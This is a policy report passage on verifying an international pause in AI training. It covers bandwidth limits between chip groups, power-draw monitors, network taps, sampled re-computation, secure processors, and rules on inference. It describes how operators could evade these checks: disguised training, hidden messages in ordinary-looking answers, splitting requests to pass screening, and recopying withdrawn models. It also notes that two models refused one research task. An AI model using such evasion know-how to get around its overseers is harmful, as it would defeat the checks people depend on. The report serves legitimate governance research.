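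They still think the cap might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. The head of the technical body could change the cap immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The burden of a lower cap would fall mostly on universities and small companies, which own many of the additional clusters that would have to move.

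### From export rules to "fixed sets"

The United States first tried to control AI through the links between chips in its October 2022 restrictions on sales to China. One test of whether a chip needed an export license was its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia kept selling slightly weaker chips to Chinese customers. According to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that these provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A year after imposing the restrictions, the government dropped the bandwidth test and judged chips by their performance instead, according to the bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

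At the same time, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a much tighter limit. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes a product with up to 256 AI chips that could communicate quickly with each other, but at no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside the product, in at least one direction. Each chip might identify itself to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key stored in tamperproof hardware. Such products could be exempt from the export restrictions, because buyers could use them for small and medium training runs but not the largest ones.

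In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, developed a similar idea called "Fixed Set", in which a chip would have fast links only to a preauthorized group of other chips and slow links to everything else. Ansari notes that the H100 already has fast links within a group, but that nothing yet enforces a speed limit on links outside it. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative, and limits imposed by a data center's other equipment as achievable in the near term.

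For a pause that starts with the chips already in use, only the second approach helps much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapted the fixed set in this way, using cables and network switches so that owners could keep their existing chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) included fixed sets in a "Compute Pause Button", a group of controls that could halt large training runs worldwide. Regulators would set a maximum bandwidth or cluster size, and data centers would need certification that they complied.

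Al Ramiah and colleagues expect fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term, but call their long-term value "increasingly questionable" as training methods change. They would use fixed sets only together with measures that directly track or limit how much computation the chips perform.

### How slow the links would have to be

The MIRI draft allows its technical body to restrict the bandwidth between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data center, but gives no number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which groups of 128 chips keep their fast internal links, but each group's connection to the outside carries only 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. A group needs 85 kilobytes per second to serve text. The limit is meant to make large training runs at least 100 times slower.

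The table compares this with the other speeds mentioned so far. It assumes a single link and a trillion-parameter model.

| Link speed | Origin | Time to send 2 terabytes of gradients | Time to send a 3-kilobyte answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | Common inside AI data centers | 40 seconds | Less than a microsecond |
| 25 Gbit/s | MIRI draft, for links between unmonitored machines | 11 minutes | 1 microsecond |
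| 8 Gbit/s (1 gigabyte per second) | American request for comments, 2023 | 33 minutes | 3 microseconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | Example limit for monitored sites, 2024 | 185 days | 0.02 seconds |

A customer would not notice a delay of 0.02 seconds. But under the same limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B onto the chips would take about 75 days. The proposed solution is to allow a fast connection at set times, for example once every 48 hours. These exceptions have not yet been worked out in detail, and inspectors would have to watch them closely.

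This example is illustrative and covers only text. A limit low enough to prevent training might also prevent a model from producing images, audio or video. Operators might have to run these services on groups of chips under extra supervision, or stop offering them. Some scientific computing also needs fast links between many chips. Ansari finds no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training without impeding legitimate scientific work.

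The size of each group of chips matters as much as the speed of the links between groups. Under the draft's assumptions, 128 H100s working alone would need about 125 years to repeat the Grok 4 run, so slow links would be a strong obstacle to training a new frontier model. But the same 128 chips would reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months without sending any data outside the group. A group of 16 would take two years, as it would outside monitored sites. However, the best models of 2024 needed roughly ten chips just to run, and ran more efficiently on larger groups, perhaps up to 128 chips. A government could therefore use slow links to block frontier training with little effect on customers, but to enforce the draft's much lower limit it would have to accept less efficient services or monitor what each group was doing.

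Slow links also do not limit the parts of AI development that are inference, such as using one model to write training text for another. If inference came to make up most of the computation in making a new model, slow links would not limit most of that computation.

### What data centers would have to change

Operators could keep all their AI chips and downgrade the connections between groups, probably by installing a new kind of network switch whose slow and fast settings inspectors can tell apart by looking. Unplugging the fast cables would also work, but it would be inconvenient as a permanent arrangement. Inspectors would need cameras and random visits to make sure that nobody changed the settings or added cables. They would also have to check the supply of network equipment to make sure that cables sold as slow really were slow, and they might want metal shielding around each group to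 block hidden radio links.

An advantage of this arrangement is that inspectors would need to see only equipment, not the code, training data or model parameters that companies and governments most want to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility as high and expects the necessary equipment to take less than two years to develop, mostly by modifying existing products. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate less than a year. Both estimates exclude the time needed to install the equipment at every large data center. Until that is done, the chips would need some other form of supervision or would have to stay off.

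The change would be easy to reverse. If the parties later agreed that large training runs were safe, operators would only have to switch the fast links back on. A government that decided to break the agreement could do the same, and its chips, power supply and cooling would all still be in place, so the slow links would give the other parties little extra time to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares this danger to the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which followed a change in domestic politics.

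Governments could gain some time by removing the site's fast switches and cables and storing them under joint guard, since a violator would first have to seize or replace them. Limits built into the chips would be harder to undo, but Al Ramiah and colleagues expect these to need several years of research and manufacturers' cooperation.

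## How inspectors check what the chips are doing

Slow links between groups of chips can block a frontier training run, but a group with fast internal links can still do a smaller forbidden run. Inspectors at a declared data center therefore need ways to tell what the chips are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that satellites and spies cannot reliably reveal this, and that the monitored country therefore has to cooperate.

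Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven would send inspectors to data centers, and five would install tamper-proof cameras. Four include checks by hardware on the chips, and four include sensors outside the chips. Only three would have inspectors re-run some of the declared work.

### Inspectors and cameras

Resident inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, check the cables and make sure that nobody brings hardware in or out. Cameras can record the site when the inspectors are elsewhere. Together, inspectors and cameras can establish where the chips are and how they are connected, but a server training a model looks the same as one running a model for customers. This monitoring reveals the site's layout and equipment, which most operators could probably tolerate.

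*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that inspections and cameras could start immediately. The MIRI draft relies on them at first, giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until better technology allows fewer visits. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this fallback reliable because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point.

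### Power and heat readings

A sensor around a power cable can measure how much electricity a chip uses without reading any of its data. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a coil that measures the current flowing to a GPU. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, then fitted a statistical model to the idling and inference only. The model flags activity that looks different from this permitted work, so inspectors do not need examples of cheating to fit it.

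The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. As recently as April, Ansari had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Ansari also reported that older classifiers had identified training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

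Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too little data to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

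Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relation:

*power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead*

Inspectors can measure only total power use. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading could therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. In the worst case on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. The uncertainty fell to about 6 percent of capacity when inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions.

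If the same 6 percent applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could secretly reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two days, but would need more than two and a half years to repeat the Grok 4 run. This is consistent with Kimpson's better results, because Kimpson tested five specific disguises, while the joint paper calculates the most any operator could hide.

Thermal cameras provide similar information, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, but they respond more slowly. Neither kind of sensor reads customers' data directly, though very detailed measurements can still reveal confidential information. Researchers have worked out the structure of a model from a GPU's magnetic emissions, so operators would probably want a limit on how precise the sensors are.

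### Recording network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Inspectors could use taps to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster, but the recordings would include customers' conversations and possibly the model itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design for a gateway that stores timestamped fingerprints of the traffic.

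These fingerprints, called hashes, are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash alone. Inspectors can therefore hold the hashes without seeing the traffic records, and later use them to check whether the records the operator produces are the real ones.

The hashes stop an operator from inventing a false history afterwards, but they do not show what the work was or whether it was allowed. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that taps also cannot rule out messages hidden inside ordinary-looking answers. The gateway is still a schematic design, though simpler taps already exist.

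### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Re-running the declared work is the most direct way to check an operator's claims. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and the operator declares that it used all the chips that day to process customers' requests.

The operator divides the day's work into small pieces, such as one minute on one server, which gives 1.8 million pieces. It keeps a record of each piece, including the code, model, inputs and outputs. It then sends the inspectors a hash of every record, which commits it to its account of the day.

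The inspectors pick some pieces at random only after they have all the hashes, because an operator who knew the sample in advance could prepare honest records for those pieces alone. The operator loads the records for those pieces into a separate cluster that both sides trust. This cluster checks them against the hashes and the recorded network traffic, runs the same work again and compares the results. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

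If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

*P = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

If 1 percent of the pieces are false, 300 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the site, and a single server could re-run 300 pieces in about five hours. Inspectors could also manage with only a few checks a day, because 1 percent of this site is 100 chips, which would need 117 days to reach the draft's limit. Three checks a day over that period would have a 97 percent chance of exposing the false records.

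Re-running therefore takes very few chips. Deciding what counts as a match is harder. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips often change the order to save time. Inspectors may accuse an honest operator of cheating if they require an exact match, but allowing small differences gives an operator room to hide something in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* addresses this problem for inference by reproducing the original results exactly.

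Training is harder to reproduce, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Operators can save intermediate states so that inspectors can repeat selected steps, but exact repetition is hard to achieve with the software that makes training fast. *OVIG* (2026) instead measures how much gradients normally differ between honest runs on different hardware and accepts differences within that range. This seems more practical, but inspectors must set the range carefully.

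AFTUNE, a scheme from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), already lets customers check a cloud company's inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in roughly this way. The company records intermediate results between blocks of the model's layers and sends the customer hashes of those results. The customer later chooses which layers and training steps to verify. A government trying to deceive a rival would be a much tougher test of the scheme.

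#### Accounting for the rest of the time

A successful check shows that the declared work was real, but the chips may also have done other work, so inspectors need to account for all the available chip-hours. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total computation with the formula used for the size of a training run. The companies would also need to share information, because a customer could divide a large job among several of them.

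Under *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator would have to show that its unverified chip-hours are too few to violate the agreement. Power readings help, since chips declared idle should draw little electricity. Re-running the declared work also helps, because it shows how long that work really takes.

### Hardware on or beside the chip

The chips could also keep records themselves. An H100 already counts its operations and the data it sends over its links, according to Ansari. But Nvidia meant these counters for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. They might be good enough for a regulator checking a cooperative company, but not for a government checking a rival.

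Stronger meters would be built into the chip. One design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each block deducts computation from an authorized allowance. The blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100-sized chip. Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter and rated the whole approach as still needing research and development.

The alternative for existing chips is to add a secure processor beside each one, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. This processor would monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. It could also take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, giving inspectors far more information than power readings do. But it would have access to the operator's most valuable secrets, so both governments would need to trust its design and manufacture. Nobody has yet published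 how much it would slow the chip down.

#### How long development would take

| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready immediately | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test, plus installation | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
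| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, plus 4 years to spread widely | Aarne and colleagues (2024), as reported by Ansari |
| Reliable checks on data center computing in general | A few years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

These are expert judgments, because nobody has installed a complete system in a large data center. The 2024 estimate for built-in meters is close to the two to five years for better chip security mentioned earlier. But the four years for deployment presumably depend on customers buying new chips. If a pause stops production, built-in meters will never reach most existing chips, however quickly engineers develop them, so the added processor is the more relevant option.

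Harack and colleagues concluded that rules on data center computing, which were not verifiable in 2025, could become verifiable within five years. They reached this estimate even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that an agreement might have to cover secret military uses of AI. Their scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in the data centers and a separate data center that both sides had verified.

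### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

All of these methods work best when training and inference look different, but reinforcement learning makes them look more alike. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and for a long task, such as writing and testing a computer program, it can take up most of the computation.

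Chips that produce these attempts should draw power much as they do when serving customers. A monitor like Kimpson's, which treats inference as normal, would therefore probably flag only the chips that adjust the parameters. Similarly, an operation counter can show how much work the chips do, but not what the developer will use it for.

Network taps are more useful because inspectors could use them to look for updated parameters being sent to the chips. A cluster serving the public can keep the same model for weeks, but in reinforcement learning the chips that generate attempts at tasks need updated parameters repeatedly. The secure processor could also check that the parameters in a chip's memory still match an approved model.

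Re-running a computation can confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not whether the answer went to a customer or into a training run. Inspectors would also need to know which models the operator is allowed to run and where the answers go. They would still have trouble if the answers left the site and someone used them for training on undeclared chips, so the value of checks at declared sites depends on how well inspectors can find hidden ones.

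Some researchers therefore concentrate on "inference-only" verification, which aims to show that chips run only approved models and never change them. Plan A would start with this and add training verification later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against putting nearly all the effort into inference-only verification. Training verification is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The MIRI draft would need training verification because it permits smaller training runs.

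### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information. A company could lose its main product if inspectors copied its model's parameters. It also stores millions of users' private conversations, and a military data center may hold plans that no government would show a rival.

The simplest way to protect an operator's code and data is to limit what inspectors see. Power sensors and cable checks require no access to either, and hashes commit an operator to its records without revealing them. When inspectors do need to re-run work, the trusted cluster could release only the result of comparing the re-run with the original.

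The operator has to trust that such a cluster will not leak anything, and the inspectors have to trust that it will not give false results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes meeting both requirements as difficult. Nvidia's "confidential computing", which isolates programs and data from the machine's owner, might help, but according to the same report, current chips probably could not withstand attacks by a determined government.

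Cryptography could reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its private data. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds where earlier protocols took minutes. It relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in their internal calculations. The method covers only inference and assumes that the model was trained correctly.

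The same paper includes a protocol that works if at least one of two servers is honest. Rival governments might adapt this by having an American server and a Chinese server do the same calculation. They could then trust a matching result without trusting each other's hardware, but each server would still need access to the private data.

Military work is the hardest case because technical protections may never satisfy a government that considers even the timing of its computations secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit the chips without entering a military base. Otherwise a government might have to either admit inspectors to the base or leave the chips off.

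### What engineers had built by late 2026

By the summer of 2026, work on verification had begun to move from papers to hardware. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME that August, describes a small group of engineers developing technology that could make a slowdown possible.

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot system that combines network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo was also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that an operator had wiped a machine's memory. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. The field most needs evidence from this kind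 of test, because almost any monitor works when the operator is honest.

The research community was still small. In May, the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together just over 100 researchers and engineers to discuss confidential computing, cryptographic proofs, re-computation and physical sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

Companies could adopt a less demanding check sooner. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how much computation they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development, except switching the chips off, depends on this information.

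Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such audits might work. Each company would log all its work in GPU-hours, along with the user, model and purpose. They concede that the basic version would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That might be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut its research by half, but not to verify a pause. Six percent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 was about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the Grok 4 training run in about eight weeks with 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilization.

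None of this amounted to a system that two rival governments could install across their data centers. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, concluded on December 1 that a treaty to pause training immediately would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would determine how soon the data centers could reopen. David acknowledges not being an expert, but the state of the pilots supports this view. Until the tools are ready, governments would have to give up many of the AI services people already use or accept much weaker evidence that nobody was training a forbidden model.

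## What monitored chips may be used for

Inspectors can enforce a rule only if it specifies which work the chips may do. The rule also determines how much of the chips' economic value is preserved during a pause, and how much overhang builds up while they run.

### From almost anything to nothing

The loosest rule would ban only large training runs. A stricter one would allow only approved models and small, supervised training runs. Governments could also restrict the chips to listed applications, such as medicine, driving, weather forecasting and scientific computing, or allow no use at all.

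| Permitted use | Economic value that survives | What inspectors must tell apart | Overhang that still builds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything except large training runs | Nearly all of it, including small-scale AI research | Large training runs from all other work | Working chips, better algorithms, new training data |
| Approved models and small supervised training | Existing AI services and some new specialized models | Approved models from altered or unlisted ones, and declared training from undeclared | Working chips, and any research or data the approved models produce |
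| Named applications | Specialized models and simulations, but no chatbots or coding agents | Listed programs from general-purpose models | Working chips, and whatever people can discover without them |
| Nothing | None until the pause ends | Chips that are on from chips that are off | The chips themselves, less wear |

Rules of intermediate strictness are harder to enforce than either the loosest or the strictest ones. If only large training runs are illegal, enforcement can rely largely on slow network links and power readings. If all use is banned, inspectors can easily check that a site's power is cut. Under the rules in between, inspectors have to know which program is running and sometimes why.

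A list of permitted applications would have to name specific programs rather than purposes such as "medicine", because the same general-purpose model can answer a doctor's question and then help someone design a better training method. Scientific computing is easier to separate from AI, because many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16 bits or fewer. For this reason, the MIRI draft would let its technical body limit the precision of a chip's arithmetic. An H100 is roughly 15 times slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 16-bit, so if inspectors could restrict 100,000 H100s to 64-bit numbers, repeating the Grok 4 training run on them would take about six years instead of five months.

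### What the MIRI draft allows

The draft lets members keep running existing models, but it has no list of approved ones. Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example of what would be allowed. The draft's detailed rules are about training, which it defines as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches that train many versions of a model with different settings. Developers could not get under the limits by using lower-precision numbers, because the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

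Suppose a hospital group wants to train a model to read scans with 10^23 FLOP, which would take 1,000 H100s about 28 hours at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization. Training runs are supervised from 10^22 FLOP and banned from 10^24, so this one would be allowed under supervision. The group would submit all its training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the data center would read the code, and either could refuse permission or demand changes. The technical body would agree beforehand which small adjustments the group could make during the run. It could also ask for copies of the model saved during training, and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

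Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away, and the site would log what they looked at. A Chinese official would still have supervised access to American patients' scans, and vice versa. The double veto would protect each government against deception by the other, but it would also let either one delay the other's industry.

The code could use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body would maintain. The list would cover model architectures, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. It is also meant to expose illegal research, since an unlisted technique in someone's code suggests that people have been developing new ones. But the list leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompts. New techniques of this kind could make existing models more capable without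 appearing in a training run.

The technical body could also grant exceptions, which the draft calls carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10^24 FLOP or create a presumption of approval for smaller runs. These exceptions may matter a lot commercially, because a company that built its driving software by further training an older general-purpose model would otherwise be subject to the draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on such training. Recommendation systems raise a similar problem, because their owners keep retraining them as people's habits change. The draft's definition of a training run does not settle whether a year of daily updates counts as one run or as a separate run each day.

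A separate article restricts research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered sites, and more efficient chips, but encourages work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modeling. Governments would enforce the restrictions mainly by keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people may be critical. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This approach depends on AI research needing many skilled people.

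### Can existing models do AI research?

Scher and colleagues treated inference leniently because the models of August 2025 did not "obviously seem capable enough" to advance the creation of superintelligence much just by running. They warned that this could change. If a model could do a large part of AI development itself, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Checking that an existing model is not doing research is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one.

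The premise still looked reasonable in early 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support the claim, but agreed with it because later evidence indicated that the model could not do research in key domains.

By autumn the evidence had changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. An agent-workday is eight hours of running an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. OpenAI judged that it had an automated "research intern", able to complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue, and they had to step in at least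 once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. According to Globaia, METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with roughly 80 percent of the speedup due to AI. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it found that AI was assisting researchers but not yet working alone on the most important parts of training.

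These figures come from inside companies, where it is hard to separate the models' contribution from that of more chips and better staff. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts under controlled conditions. It used eight research problems written for the study, including choosing data to train a language model and making a model resist adversarial prompts. A model or an expert decided which experiments to run and how to interpret them, while the same coding agent did the programming for both. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. The standard for each problem was the best human attempt, drawn from 24 experts, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

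Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing time as that standard, which means it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95 percent confidence interval for this multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, including the H100, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend, in which the efficiency of the best models doubled about every three months after December 2025. The quality of the models' final results doubled more slowly, roughly every 15 months.

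The test favors models in some ways. Every problem came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half. The models also did not have to choose a problem worth solving. None of 540 model submissions contained an idea that was new to the literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions, so the lack of new ideas may be due as much to the 40-hour problems as to the models.

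The draft's premise is therefore out of date for the models available in late 2026. Running them does advance AI research, at least when people direct the work. This evidence does not show that the models could replace those people altogether.

### How permitted inference adds to the overhang

A pause on the draft's terms would make most of this research illegal, so the remaining worry is people who break the law or get around it. A group that once needed dozens of experts might manage with a few, which would leave officials with fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

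The group would not need many chips either. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, a full attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventieth of the level at which supervision of training begins under the draft. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site, could run nearly ten attempts a day. A thousand attempts would take three and a half months and cost about $180,000 in fees for the models, which the group could rent from a legal data center. A thousand related experiments might count as one training run under the draft, but no inspector would be watching such a small cluster. Methods that work on one chip sometimes fail on 100,000, so the group would not know which of its discoveries were valuable until it could try them at scale, but it could keep them all until the pause ended.

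Models can also write training data. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text). A site with 10,000 H100s running at 10 percent of their 16-bit speed could write about 430 billion tokens a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. In five weeks it could write as many tokens as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, roughly 15 trillion. Much of that text might be useless, but worked solutions to mathematical or programming problems are easier to check, and an operator could keep only the correct ones. Power readings would not distinguish this work from ordinary inference, and the draft does not clearly forbid storing the results.

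How far algorithms could improve on a fixed stock of chips depends on how much the research still needs people. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an economic model of AI research by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to human staff, improvements in algorithms would lead to further improvements without outside help under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of the money still went to people, this would happen only under the more favorable half of the settings, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, but the results do suggest that holding the number of chips constant would not by itself hold back progress. This is why permitted inference affects how many chips would have to be retired to keep pace with better algorithms.

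### Ways to control inference

If models become able to automate AI research, Barnett writes, inspectors could look for forbidden work in the requests a model receives or check that chips run only approved models that are not dangerous. Governments could also limit total inference or withdraw the strongest models.

#### Screening requests

AI companies already screen requests for signs that a user is trying to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues consider it unclear how comprehensive this screening is. Under MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the draft, monitored sites would confirm that their chips are not used for prohibited training or research.

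AI research is harder to recognize than weapons work, since much of it is ordinary programming and data cleaning. The draft lets anyone train a small model without permission, and someone doing that would ask for the same help as someone secretly testing methods for a large one. A careful user could also split a project into requests that each look harmless. Two Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, refused one of Jaffe and Sherburn's eight problems and did the other seven.

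Strict screening would also block safety research. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. Fortune (2026) notes that others share this hope, while many safety experts fear that capabilities would advance faster. A pause is meant to give safety research time to catch up, so banning the best available research assistants would be a real loss. Screening also requires someone to read customers' requests, unlike most other checks at data centers.

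#### Limiting the amount

The MIRI draft would let its technical body limit how fast chips run. A limit on all chips would slow illegal research and ordinary services by the same proportion, unless operators could tell the two apart.

Limits on each customer's use could prevent a large research program from running under one name, provided that data centers checked who their customers were. These limits look more selective because AI researchers are typically heavy users. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in August 2026, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. But an attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems needs only about $180 of inference, or $36 a day over the five days allowed, and a limit low enough to stop that would also stop many programmers from doing their jobs.

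#### Approving some models and withdrawing others

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would keep existing chips only to run "low-capability AIs". It considers verifying this difficult but possible. Inspectors would have to check which model was running, but would not need to examine customers' requests.

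Someone would have to decide which models count as low capability. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest one possible cutoff. On four of their problems, Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was 0.14 times as efficient as the best human attempts, while Opus 5.0, from 2026, was 1.12 times as efficient. A cutoff at the end of 2025 would therefore remove most of the measured research ability and leave people with that year's chatbots and coding assistants, which were already in wide use. AI companies would lose their best products, and their customers would lose whatever they had built on them.

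However, a model's name doesn't fully indicate what it can do. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its performance became statistically indistinguishable from that of the newer Opus 5.5, at a 42 percent higher total cost. An approval would have to specify how much computation a model may use on a task, or include a margin for users who use more than the testers did.

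In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the decline. If a pause banned only the strongest models, the chips would probably stay just as busy with older ones. That would be good for customers, but it also means withdrawing a model would not reduce the supply of inference for research.

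People could also start using withdrawn models again. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model an unsolved problem, since developers make many copies during training and anyone can copy the files again. The leading openly published models take up about a terabyte, so one would fit in the memory of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Barnett concludes that governments would then have to gather and monitor even small clusters. Lowering the cap to eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, would help only until someone compressed the model to fit.

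Of these controls, a cutoff by model seems the most useful at large data centers, because inspectors could enforce it without judging anyone's intentions. It would be much less effective for small clusters. The best time to impose it is before a dangerous model exists, but by late 2026 companies had already released models that did well on research tasks.

### Does permitted use give anyone a reason to join?

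Owners can keep earning money from chips that stay on, but could lose much of what they paid if they had to switch them off for years. Barnett argues that allowing inference makes restraint less expensive and politically easier. The MIRI draft lets states keep their chips for the same reasons.

Scher and colleagues also want to make access to chips a benefit of membership. Only members could own or operate chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone else. This resembles the bargain over nuclear power, in which countries without nuclear weapons may have reactors if they accept inspections.

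For most countries, the incentive to join is weaker than it looks, because the draft would still let non-members rent supervised chips over the internet. A country with no large data centers could get much of the benefit without joining. Scher and colleagues say that members could cut off this access too, which would make the incentive much stronger. Doing so would also punish hospitals and businesses in non-member countries for their governments' decisions.

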